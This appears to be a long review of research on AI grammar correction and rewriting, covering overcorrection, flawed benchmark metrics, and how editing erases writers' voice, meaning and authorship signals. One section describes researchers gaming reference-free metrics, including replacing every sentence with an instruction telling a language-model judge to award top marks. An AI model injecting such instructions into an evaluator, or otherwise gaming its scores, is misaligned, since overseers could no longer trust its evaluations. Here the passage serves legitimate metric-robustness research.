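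Plain prompts still cause overcorrection in much newer models. When Karpo and Chernodub simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to fix grammar and spelling, its precision on BEA-2019 was about 53 percent and its F0.5 about 56. Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to training, because language models learn to produce probable text, and learning to follow instructions gives them further freedom to rephrase.

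Staruch and colleagues' remedy was to train Google's Gemma 2 on faulty sentences first and then only on correct ones, which taught it to leave text alone. Developers of earlier neural correctors had often removed correct sentences from the training data because their programs corrected too little. The larger of the two Gemma versions reached an F0.5 of 78.7 on BEA-2019, a record for a single model at the time.

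The last stage of training can trade recall for precision. Using the smaller version, the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model. Raising it fivefold increased precision from 65.9 to 79.7 percent but cut recall from 58.2 to 24.8 percent. F0.5 peaked between those two learning rates. A developer who tunes to F0.5 therefore accepts the weight it gives needless edits relative to missed errors.

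In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning also raised the F0.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 45.9 to 66.0 on BEA-2019's development set. This is a separate part of the benchmark, on which scores tend to be lower.

Other remedies don't change the model. Goto and colleagues used majority voting: they had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in enough of the eight versions. Fixes such as "has" to "have" tend to recur, while stylistic rewording varies between attempts. On BEA-2019, voting raised the F0.5 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 56.3 to 68.7, as precision rose by 19 points and recall fell by 9. But voting still keeps any change the model makes every time, even if it removes a deliberate "me and my sister".

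With stricter prompts and batches of sentences, Karpo and Chernodub raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's F0.5 on BEA-2019 from about 56 to 78.3 and its precision to 82.3 percent. Batching alone made models leave more sentences unchanged. Gemini left 33.8 percent of the development set unchanged when it received one sentence at a time and 50.5 percent when it received 120. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 43.8 to 80.7 percent. The researchers suspect that a long request spreads the model's attention more thinly, but they did not test this.

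Some of that restraint is a failure to correct errors. Staruch and colleagues count errors in about 67 percent of the sentences in the development set. At the largest batch size, then, Gemini left at least 18 percent of all the sentences unchanged despite their errors, and Qwen3-8B left at least 48 percent. An automatic fluency score also fell as batches grew. The strongest models got their best F0.5 with batches of about 15 sentences.

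A good result on learners' essays may not carry over to writers who make few mistakes. If a program makes needless changes at a steady rate, those changes make up more of its edits when there is less to fix. Goto and colleagues tested this on CWEB-G, a benchmark of website text with few errors. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 52.3 percent on BEA-2019 but only 19.8 percent on CWEB-G. Voting raised the CWEB-G figure to 37.9 percent, but about three in five edits still didn't match the reference. Even prompts that ask only for grammar corrections can change an essay's meaning, and grammar-only correction removes a little of the signal that identifies its author.

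### Good corrections that score badly

An edit can be good without matching the reference correction. Most benchmarks have one or two references per sentence, but *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even short sentences have more than 1,000 valid corrections on average. References also contain mistakes. From a manual check, Staruch and colleagues estimated that at least about 5 percent of the corrected sentences in BEA-2019's training and development sets had faulty annotations, mostly errors the annotators had missed.

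Labib and colleagues collected 1,730 corrections in which their fine-tuned GPT-4o had differed from the reference. Two other language models compared each correction with the reference, and two human experts settled the cases where the models disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's correction in 35.6 percent of cases and the reference in 26.2 percent, and rated the two equally valid in the rest. By this count, about 74 percent of the apparent mistakes were at least as good as the reference.

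Most of GPT-4o's advantage came from the AI judges. The published percentages imply that the human experts rated 69 percent of the pairs they decided as equal, preferred the reference in 18 percent, and preferred GPT-4o's version in 13 percent. They saw only the harder cases, so this doesn't show that they would have overruled the AI judges on the other pairs. Their ratings support the finding that references miss many acceptable corrections, but give less support to the idea that GPT-4o's versions were better.

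The problem is worst for fluent rewrites. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores with human rankings in SEEDA, a collection of judgements about 14 sets of corrections to the same student essays. People ranked a set of fluent human rewrites first and GPT-3.5's corrections second, but the automatic metric ERRANT ranked them 14th and 12th. ERRANT also ranked a set of minimal human corrections 13th, while people ranked it fifth. So ERRANT can penalise careful minimal editing too, if the editor chooses different fixes from the annotator who wrote the reference.

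SEEDA's judges rated whole sentences in one version and individual edits in the other, according to *gec-metrics* (2025), a paper about a software library for these tests. The two sets of rewrites came first and second both times. In the whole-sentence version, ERRANT's correlation with the human ranking was 0.24 without those two sets and −0.66 with them. With only fourteen systems, two can change a correlation substantially, but the comparisons of individual sentences show the same pattern. When Ryu and colleagues paired a rewrite with a more traditional correction, ERRANT's scores matched human judgments only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

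ERRANT penalises edits that differ from the reference, whether or not they change the writer's voice. Its low scores for rewrites may suit someone who wants to keep her own voice, but a rewrite that kept all of her habits could score as badly as one that erased them.

### High scores without a correction

Some metrics score a corrected sentence without a reference correction, either on its own or by comparing it with the draft. Their rankings of ordinary programs usually agree well with people's, but Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) showed in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* that these metrics are easy to exploit. For each kind of metric, the researchers built a program only to maximise the score, not to correct errors, and compared the results with those of ten real correctors.

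- SOME combines three scores trained on human ratings, with weights of 0.55 for grammar, 0.43 for fluency and 0.02 for preserving meaning. The researchers searched more than a million sentences for the one with the best grammar and fluency scores, and their program returned it for every input. The sentence was "The weather is mild." It scored 1.01, and the best real corrector scored 0.85.
- Scribendi gives a point when the new sentence is more predictable to a language model and its surface wording is still close to the draft. Replacing one word was often enough. "You will be interesting in this job?" became "What will be interesting in this job?" The program earned 4,179 of 4,384 possible points, compared with 2,200 for the best real corrector.
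- IMPARA estimates a sentence's quality, after a check that it resembles the draft in meaning. The program looked up well-written sentences on similar subjects, and answered the same question about the job with "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." It scored 0.91, and the best real corrector scored 0.76.
- Language-model judges mark a correction from 1 to 5. The program replaced every sentence with an instruction to award a 5, and came first in five of six tests. The judges were relatively small or old models, so stronger ones may resist this.

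A corrector that games a metric by answering everything with a remark about the weather is an example of adversarial Goodhart, and no company would sell one. But a score can also favour overcorrection without anyone cheating. Labib and colleagues found that, on BEA-2019's development set, the original GPT-4o scored 0.68 on Scribendi and their fine-tuned version scored 0.52, although the original's F0.5 was 20 points lower. They attribute this to the metric's penalty for extensive changes, but that penalty should lower the score of the model that changes more. A likelier reason is that Scribendi rewards predictability, and a model that smooths out ordinary sentences makes them more predictable.

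Combining metrics makes cheating harder, because a trick that raises the score on one metric often fails on another. When Goto and colleagues averaged the rankings from SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, three of the four cheating programs fell into the bottom half. The fourth, built to exploit IMPARA, still came fifth out of 14, ahead of six real correctors.

The risk grows if a developer trains an assistant to maximise a score like this. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward model trained on SEEDA's human judgements, and reports that the model captures the judges' preferences for grammaticality and fluency. The paper uses the model only to evaluate correctors, but an assistant tuned to it would learn to satisfy those preferences, whether or not the writer shared them.

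### Judges who do not know the writer

Ryu and colleagues built a metric called SURE to recognise good rewrites without rewarding fluency alone. They trained it on comparisons between two corrections of the same sentence, and it gives separate scores for grammaticality, fluency and faithfulness to the draft's meaning. Its correlation with the human ranking of whole sentences was 0.97, compared with −0.66 for ERRANT.

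The comparisons used to train SURE show how little preserving meaning can count in an overall preference. Three language models chose the better correction in each of 2,400 pairs. The correction they preferred overall was also the one they judged more grammatical in 99 percent of pairs and more fluent in 91 percent, but more faithful in only 53 percent, which is close to chance. The models could not declare a tie on any criterion, so many of the faithfulness choices may have been near ties. Even so, a model trained only on the overall choices would learn far more about fluency than about keeping the writer's meaning.

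People also tended to prefer rewrites. Ryu and colleagues had four annotators check 100 pairs. The annotators reached a consensus on 12 pairs in which only one version was a rewrite, and they chose the rewrite in 10 of them. The sample is tiny, but rewrites also ranked highest in SEEDA's much larger set of judgements.

Like the raters in preference training, SEEDA's judges do not know the author. If they compared the error-corrected boat message with the fluent version, they would probably choose the fluent one. A metric that matched these judges perfectly would also score it higher, but that agreement would not show whether the result sounded like the writer.

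A separate score for faithfulness doesn't solve this either, because an edit can preserve a sentence's meaning and still replace the way its author talks. Zhan and colleagues come closer by penalising overcorrection separately, but they first exempt any edit that their model rates as grammatical, faithful and more fluent. They then set the size of the penalty to maximise agreement with SEEDA's judges, so if those judges like needless but elegant changes, tuning will lower the penalty.

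It also matters whose writing a benchmark includes. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) points out that SEEDA covers only language learners. Another collection, GMEG-Data, includes writing by native speakers, which has fewer errors. Many learners want to sound like native speakers, so a judge who rewards natural English may be rewarding what they want. The same standard is much less useful to a fluent writer who breaks a rule on purpose, and a judge who sees only one sentence cannot tell her deliberate fragment from a learner's mistake.

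## What rewriting does to style and meaning in before-and-after comparisons

A benchmark can penalise a program for removing a writer's habit only if the annotator kept that habit. Before-and-after comparisons use the writer's draft as the baseline instead. Researchers take texts that people wrote without AI, ask a model to edit them, and measure the same features in both versions.

A before-and-after comparison uses each text as its own control. Some people use more contractions than others, so a difference between edited texts and a separate group of unedited ones could come from the writers. If a single draft goes from twenty contractions to twelve, the edit caused the drop, because the writer, subject and occasion have not changed. But the comparison can't show whether the writer would have accepted the edit or whether a reader would notice it.

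### Three hundred stories and thirteen markers

Tom van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* compares 300 personal stories with AI rewrites of them. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources that included transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The generic prompt asked the model to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", another asked it to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third asked only for a rewrite.

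Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style and formality. Under the generic prompt, every marker moved in the same direction in all three models. These are nine of them, averaged across the models:

| Marker | Change | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% | 1.12 |
| Commas | +67% | 1.40 |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% | 1.59 |
| Emotion words | +14% | 0.58 |
| Word length | +9% | 1.50 |
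| Sentence length | +7% | 0.33 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "but" | −8% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

The percentage for dashes is so large because the originals had few. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because van Nuenen calculated them differently for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words.

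The fall in contractions also varied by type of text and was largest in transcribed speech. For Reddit posts, the study's main text reports a fall but its supplement reports a rise, possibly because the supplement's table covers only GPT-5.4.

The models differed more in the size of their changes than in the kind. The average effect size, ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The pattern held when van Nuenen repeated the rewriting on smaller samples and varied the models' randomness setting.

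### Richer vocabulary and fewer traces of the writer

The rise in vocabulary diversity could easily look like an improvement. The measure, MTLD, is the average number of words in a text before repetition lowers the share of distinct words to 72 percent. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, cite research that uses vocabulary diversity as a feature in automated essay scoring. A scorer that rewarded it would tend to favour the rewritten stories, even though they had fewer contractions and used the first person less.

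Some edits affect both counts. "I", "and" and "so" are among the words people repeat most in a personal story, so removing them makes the remaining vocabulary more diverse, as does replacing a repeated noun. The draft about the boat uses "its" and "wreck" twice each, so 17 of its 19 words are distinct, compared with 24 of 25 in the cover-letter version. The draft scores lower partly because its joke depends on repeating "wreck".

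The 53 percent rise does not hold for AI editing in general. Shan and colleagues had three open models edit 1,000 texts, including Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, research abstracts and Reddit posts, using 31 prompts that ranged from fixing grammar to adding detail. Across the 273,420 edited texts they analysed, vocabulary diversity rose only slightly. By contrast, the vocabulary of texts that AI models wrote from scratch was about two standard deviations more diverse than that of human texts.

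Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Shan and colleagues used different models, many texts that were already formal, and prompts that set a target for how much to change. They also found that the stylistic trace of editing varied with the model, the type of edit and the amount of text changed. So a developer can't assume that a result from personal stories will hold for abstracts, or the reverse.

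### Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice

Van Nuenen included the prompt that only asked for a rewrite to check whether the word "improve" was causing the changes. It wasn't, since the average effect size was 1.16 with that prompt and 1.11 with the generic one.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average by 32 percent, to 0.76, which is still close to the usual threshold for a large effect. Even with this instruction, Claude and Gemini changed the stories more than GPT-5.4 did with the generic prompt, so switching models could help a writer more than adding the instruction.

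The voice prompt reduced the effects of rewriting on emotion words and word length by about 55 percent, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent. Vocabulary diversity still rose by 35 percent. Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt is better at limiting what a model adds than at protecting what it removes. Contractions don't fit that explanation, because the generic prompt removed them and the voice prompt brought the average change close to zero. Perhaps the models treat contractions, but not the frequency of "I" or "and", as an obvious sign of voice.

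With Claude, the request also made the stories more alike. Van Nuenen found that 45 of 58 style measurements varied less across Claude's rewrites than across the original stories under the generic prompt, and 55 did under the voice prompt. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, that number rose little or not at all.

One of Claude's rewrites suggests how this might happen. The writer said they "became worried" after noticing a stranger's distressing username. Asked to preserve the voice, Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and described a deep, almost instinctive need to see people doing well. The rewrite has a strong voice, but a stock literary one that would fit many other people's stories.

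### From telling events to looking back on them

The rewrites also changed how close the narrator seemed to the experience. After a break-up, one person wrote, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The facts are the same, but the added comma and the full "cannot" make the writer sound more composed.

Van Nuenen counted five further markers to look for this across all the stories. Under the generic prompt, clauses about actions and perceptions became less common (*d* = −0.31), as did phrases such as "I walked" (−0.29) and words such as "because" (−0.47). Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (0.49) and abstract nouns such as "realization" (0.58) became more common. A typical rewrite therefore contained less narration of events and more reflection on them.

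The voice prompt almost eliminated the loss of action clauses but reduced the loss of causal words only slightly, to −0.39. These are word counts, so they don't measure whether a rewrite conveyed a cause in some other way, such as by putting two events side by side. If a rewrite left out a reason the writer had given, it changed the meaning as well as the style.

### Matching rewrites to their originals

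Van Nuenen also tested whether software could match a rewrite to its original by style. For each rewrite made with the generic prompt, a program searched the 300 originals for the one with the most similar character patterns and word length. It chose correctly for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected from random guessing. Matching on word-based measures gave similar results.

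These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the program could match a story to its author's own second draft. Matching could also fail if rewriting increased word length by the same amount in every story, because a rewrite's closest original might then be another writer's, even though the differences between writers were intact. The narrower spread of the rewrites suggests that some differences did disappear, but the matching test alone can't distinguish lost differences from a uniform shift. The test also used only one text per writer, while authorship attribution uses several to identify a writer's habits.

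Nature Asia (2026) reports that, after AI rewriting, computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics, although some links between wording and personality remained.

### The writer's own revision as a baseline

People also change their style when they revise, so some of these shifts might be normal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) checks this using 86 essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, whose writers had revised them after getting expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's feedback, and compared each AI revision with the writer's own.

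The models replaced far more of the wording than the writers did. The researchers measured this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use each word at the same rate and rises as their word use diverges. The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Given the same feedback and asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the writers.

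When making general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, whereas the writers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent. The models' cuts were much larger than the 9 percent fall in van Nuenen's stories, but his figure covers only first-person pronouns, and "I" is harder to remove from a story about one's own break-up than from an argument about cars.

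Abdulhai and colleagues used five kinds of prompt: general revision, minimal editing, grammar correction, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expansion. The "minimal" prompt also produced large changes, including a 31 to 56 percent drop in pronouns. But in that prompt, the researchers told the model to rewrite the essay and keep it to a similar length. A model could follow that instruction and still replace every sentence, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a writer asks for light editing.

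The grammar prompt is a better test of whether a model limits its changes. The researchers measured changes in content using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. On one embedding, grammar edits without feedback moved the essays by an average of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt. On a second embedding, adding the expert's feedback to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the movement for both models.

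One likely reason is that the feedback explained how to improve the whole essay, so a model that was also asked to revise for grammar had conflicting instructions. In products that combine a user's request with other guidance, a narrow request may therefore not keep the edits narrow.

Even with the grammar prompt, a model could change an essay's argument. One student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence unchanged when revising the essay. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited the claim to "the near term" and added a recommendation to continue "cautious, well-regulated testing". The student had wanted the time and energy to go to ordinary cars and driver education instead, so the edit changed a rejection of the technology into an argument for delaying it.

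Writers change their arguments too. Another student was wary of self-driving cars in the first draft but listed several benefits. In revision, the student added a clear thesis against popularising them, with new arguments about lost jobs and inattention. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft included the statement, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology." Both revisions took a more definite position than the draft, but in opposite directions. Measuring only how far each revision moved from the draft would not show whether the new position came from the student or the model.

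The students' revisions are a limited human baseline, and their size is not a target for an assistant, because a student who changed little may have been short of time rather than satisfied with the draft. All 86 essays also addressed the same subject. The researchers give examples of altered claims in these essays but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how often a grammar edit changes a conclusion.

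### How meaning can change while similarity stays high

Van Nuenen reached a more reassuring conclusion, taking his measurements as confirmation that rewriting mainly changed form and left the content alone. He converted each story and its rewrite into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22.

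Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding program, among others, and concluded that AI editing alters meaning. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study used for comparison. A rewrite about the same break-up is bound to look more similar to the original than a random story does. The AI revisions of the essays looked very different from the drafts because the study compared them with the writers' own smaller revisions.

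Neither comparison can establish whether a particular claim survived the rewrite, because embeddings respond strongly to topic and wording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a common definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other differences a similarity score can miss, such as reversing who did what to whom or attaching a description to the wrong noun.

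Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check meant to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It approved all 56 harmful changes, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and still scored 0.96 for similarity. The harmful changes scored between 0.83 and almost 1, overlapping with the range of 0.87 to 0.99 for 15 faithful rewordings. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the hardest changes to detect, which matters for any edit that adds or removes a hedge.

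Van Nuenen's average scores fall within the range of scores for Frias's harmful changes. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because one comes from whole stories and the other from short instructions. But they show that a text can score 0.85 or 0.90 even when a claim has been reversed.

The problem may be worse in longer texts, where a single changed word makes up less of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two 40-odd-word sentences about grant funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

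Embeddings can partly detect such changes. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that changed a similar amount of wording, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score about 79 to 90 percent of the time. But no single cut-off worked well, because the score also depended on how many words had changed. Each condition had only ten pairs of texts.

This weakness also affects the evidence from the essays. The models replaced many more words than the students did, so some of the large movement in the embeddings may reflect new wording for the same ideas. The altered sentences are better evidence of changed meaning than the embedding distances. Together, the two studies suggest that a rewrite usually keeps the subject and the main events but can change how strongly a claim is made, how far it applies or the reason behind it.

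### When the topic survives but the attitude does not

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separates topic from attitude. Chen and Chen took short messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, politeness and distress. They had four open models polish the messages, then used programs trained on human writing to estimate the original ratings from the polished versions.

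When prompted to polish messages and keep their meaning, Llama-3.1-8B changed 36 percent of the wording. Programs that read the rewritten messages could still identify the topic and whether the message was positive or negative almost as well as before. But they kept only 67 percent of their ability to rank messages by politeness and 42 percent of their ability to rank them by hostility. In one case, the rewrite kept the writer's prediction but removed the contempt, changing "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

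Across models and prompts, the hostility signal fell by about 10 points for each additional 10 percent of the wording changed, while the topic signal fell by less than one point. Qwen3-14B, which changed only 10 percent of the wording, preserved at least 94 percent of every social signal. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21 percent of the wording but preserved at least 89 percent of each social signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. The models were removing the swearing, repeated punctuation and other forms that expressed the attitude.

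Chen and Chen also tested whether editing shifts every text in the same way without erasing the differences, a possibility that van Nuenen's matching test left open. If so, a program trained on polished messages should learn to allow for the shift. Theirs recovered only 39 percent of the lost hostility signal and 54 percent of the lost politeness signal. Editing seems to have erased much of the information, because messages with different levels of hostility had become nearly identical.

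Llama's polishing made messages seem more distressed at every level, with the largest increase among the calmest writers, so the average rose while the differences between people shrank. Because an average can hide this kind of loss, the 14 percent rise in emotion words in van Nuenen's stories doesn't prove that the rewrites conveyed the writers' feelings better.

The polishing models were much smaller than the commercial ones in van Nuenen's study, and the readers were programs rather than people. Many senders would be glad to have an insult removed, but someone writing a formal complaint may want the recipient to see that she is angry. An edit that hid her anger would still pass a check on topic and sentiment.

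A stricter check compares claims instead of overall similarity. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), an experiment on polishing research papers, uses a checker that accepts an edit only if it keeps the same claims "with the same strength and scope". The edit may not add or remove a hedge, or turn an aim into an achievement. This rule would reject adding "in the near term" to the student's conclusion about self-driving cars, even if the similarity score were high, but would allow "cannot stop crying" because it changes no claim.

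## Whether software can still recognise the writer after editing

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text by comparing it with texts by known authors. If a program can identify a writer's messages before an assistant edits them but not afterwards, the edit has removed something that set that writer apart. Unlike the matching test in *Voice Under Revision*, attribution can use many texts by each writer.

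### How a program attributes a text

In the simplest version, the true author is always on a fixed list of candidates.

1. Researchers collect many texts by each candidate and set a few aside for testing.
2. A program converts every text into numbers.
3. Using the texts that were not set aside, the program learns what each candidate's numbers usually look like.
4. It converts a test text in the same way and names the candidate who fits best.
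5. Researchers count how often it is right. With 50 candidates, guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time.

Stylometry, one of the two main ways to do the second step, counts features that researchers choose in advance, such as function words or short runs of characters. It would count "me and" and the "its" without an apostrophe in the draft about the boat. Such habits can identify people even without the subject matter. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a test in which researchers hid the content words in texts by 64,248 Amazon users, and a program could still judge fairly well whether two texts had the same author.

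The other way is a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The best known is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). According to *PersonalBench* (2026), its developers trained it on millions of Reddit posts. Training moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart, so the network learns which habits matter without anyone specifying them.

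LUAR may also learn what people write about. Someone who posts about boats every week is easy to identify by topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that training on a diverse set of authors makes the network more likely to rely on lasting habits, but warns that separating style from topic completely may be impossible. LUAR also makes many mistakes. In one test reported in *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), it would rate a pair of texts by the same author as more alike than a pair by different authors about 78 percent of the time.

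### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used both kinds of program to measure what AI editing removes. Their measure, the Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER), is the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

$$\text{IER} = \text{accuracy on original messages} - \text{accuracy on edited messages}$$

The main test used posts by 50 bloggers. LUAR built a profile of each blogger from about 60 posts, then attributed 200 other posts with 81.5 percent accuracy (163 posts). After Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrote those 200 posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy fell to 15 percent (30 posts). Guessing would have got about four right, so some trace of the writers remained, but LUAR had lost about 84 percent of its advantage over guessing.

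Malik and Awan repeated the test on work emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and on Reuters news stories. All three collections are older than modern generative AI. The table shows the accuracy of LUAR and a stylometric program before and after the heavy rewrite.

| Texts | Writers | Guessing | LUAR | Stylometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
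| Work email | 20 | 5% | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% |
| News | 25 | 4% | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

Signatures could have explained the email results, since a program can attribute a message signed "Jeff" from the name alone. When Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy before rewriting fell to 58 percent, but rewriting still lowered it by 39 points.

On the blogs, the two programs recognised writers almost equally well before editing, but LUAR's accuracy fell far more afterwards. The stylometric program counted whole words as well as runs of characters, so it could probably still use the subject matter. A blog post about a dog will usually still mention the dog after a rewrite. An IER therefore depends on the assistant, prompt, texts and attribution program, and a company could make its assistant look harmless by choosing a program that relies on topic.

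### Telling style from topic

Malik and Awan checked what the programs relied on by shuffling the words in each text, which destroys the phrasing but keeps nearly all the evidence about the topic. MiniLM is the kind of general-purpose embedding that van Nuenen used to compare meanings. Its attribution accuracy fell only slightly, from 38.5 to 36 percent, while LUAR's fell from 71 to 20.5 percent. Malik and Awan concluded that LUAR was the better tool for measuring lost style and that MiniLM would understate the loss.

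The check shows that LUAR depends on word order, but not that it ignores topic. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data, which may have lowered LUAR's accuracy further.

The news results suggest that LUAR does use topic when topic helps identify the writer. Each Reuters journalist in the collection covered a particular beat, so a rewritten story about the same industry still pointed to the same reporter. LUAR therefore lost only one point, which was not statistically significant. The style had still changed, since accuracy fell substantially when Malik and Awan attributed the stories by function words alone, and the stylometric program lost 10 points. A publisher that tested an assistant only with LUAR, and only on its specialist reporters, could wrongly conclude that their styles had survived.

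### Lighter edits and other models

Most of the damage came from rewriting rather than correction. When the prompt asked the model to fix only grammar and spelling, the stylometric program lost 5 points on the blogs and 3.7 on the emails, though the loss on the emails was not significant. Malik and Awan also tried a grammar corrector that does not generate new prose. LUAR lost 15 points with that corrector, compared with 66.5 with the heavy rewrite.

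Fifteen points is still a noticeable loss, and it shows why an IER of zero would be a poor target. Consistent mistakes help identify a writer. If she always writes "its" for "it's", correcting it makes her harder to recognise, but she may be glad to lose the habit. The measure counts that correction the same way as the loss of a phrase she wanted to keep.

A third prompt asked the model to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice. This reduced the loss for the stylometric program, but most of the signal that LUAR relied on still disappeared. Van Nuenen's voice prompt also only partly worked.

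The losses were not limited to the main rewriting model, which had only 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models in the same family caused similar losses, and so did two commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lowered LUAR's score by 58.5 points on the blogs and 53.8 on the emails, and Google's Gemini Flash lowered it by 60.5 and 52.5. Those models are well behind today's best, so *Voice Under Revision*, which tested newer ones, is better evidence that the problem persists. The matching program there rarely linked Claude's or Gemini's rewrites to their originals.

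### Whether more messages help

A correspondent usually sees more than one message, and a habit too faint to notice in one email may be obvious after ten. Malik and Awan tested this with 20 of the bloggers by pooling several of a writer's posts before each attempt to identify them. LUAR identified every writer from eight original posts, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50 percent, however many it had.

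The plateau suggests that the model kept moving some writers' posts away from their profiles in a consistent direction, because pooling would have averaged out random noise. LUAR built those profiles from unedited posts, so part of the loss may come from a shift that a reader could learn to allow for. A colleague who has only received someone's edited emails, for example, might learn to recognise the edited style. But rewriting also made the posts harder to tell apart, which would limit how much anyone could learn.

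It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Heavy editing by a human would presumably lower LUAR's accuracy too, and Malik and Awan leave a comparison with human edits of similar size to future work.

They also warn of "double erasure", where a rewritten message can't be traced to its author and an AI detector doesn't flag it either. Shan and colleagues give this some support, as stylometric features were much worse at separating AI-edited text from human text than from AI-generated text. Newer detectors do better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 who had written the prose in a sample of documents. It was right for about 81 percent of those in which an AI had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, and for all of the fully human ones. Some of the polishing changed only about 2 percent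 of the words.

### How much polishing narrows the range of complexity

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied how polishing affects the differences across a whole group, rather than the attribution of text to individuals. They tracked online writing over time and ran controlled tests with three older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro.

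In the first of these tests, the models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all written before ChatGPT. One prompt asked only for a rephrasing. The other asked for the best syntax and grammar plus any other necessary revisions, which allowed much more than error correction. The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures that included the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They compared the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) before and after rewriting.

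Variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and source. Sourati and colleagues report falls of 21 to 50 percent, although one of the ten is only about 18 percent when calculated from the published variances. Because variance squares every distance, these percentages overstate how much closer the texts move to the average. A 50 percent fall in variance brings texts about 29 percent closer, and a 21 percent fall about 11 percent closer.

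The narrowing also did not happen in every case. Llama made the abstracts 23 percent more varied when asked for the best syntax and grammar. Results on four other collections were mixed. Every model reduced the variation among speeches from the US Congress, by 23 to 58 percent, but GPT-3.5 left the variance of student essays almost unchanged under both prompts. In a collection of essays that only 57 people wrote in response to news stories, none of the changes under these two prompts was significant.

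Complexity is also a rough stand-in for style, because two people can use equally varied vocabulary and equally long sentences and still sound nothing like each other. The share of distinct words depends partly on a text's length, so a model that made texts more similar in length could bring their scores closer together without changing anyone's style.

### Inferring personality and other traits

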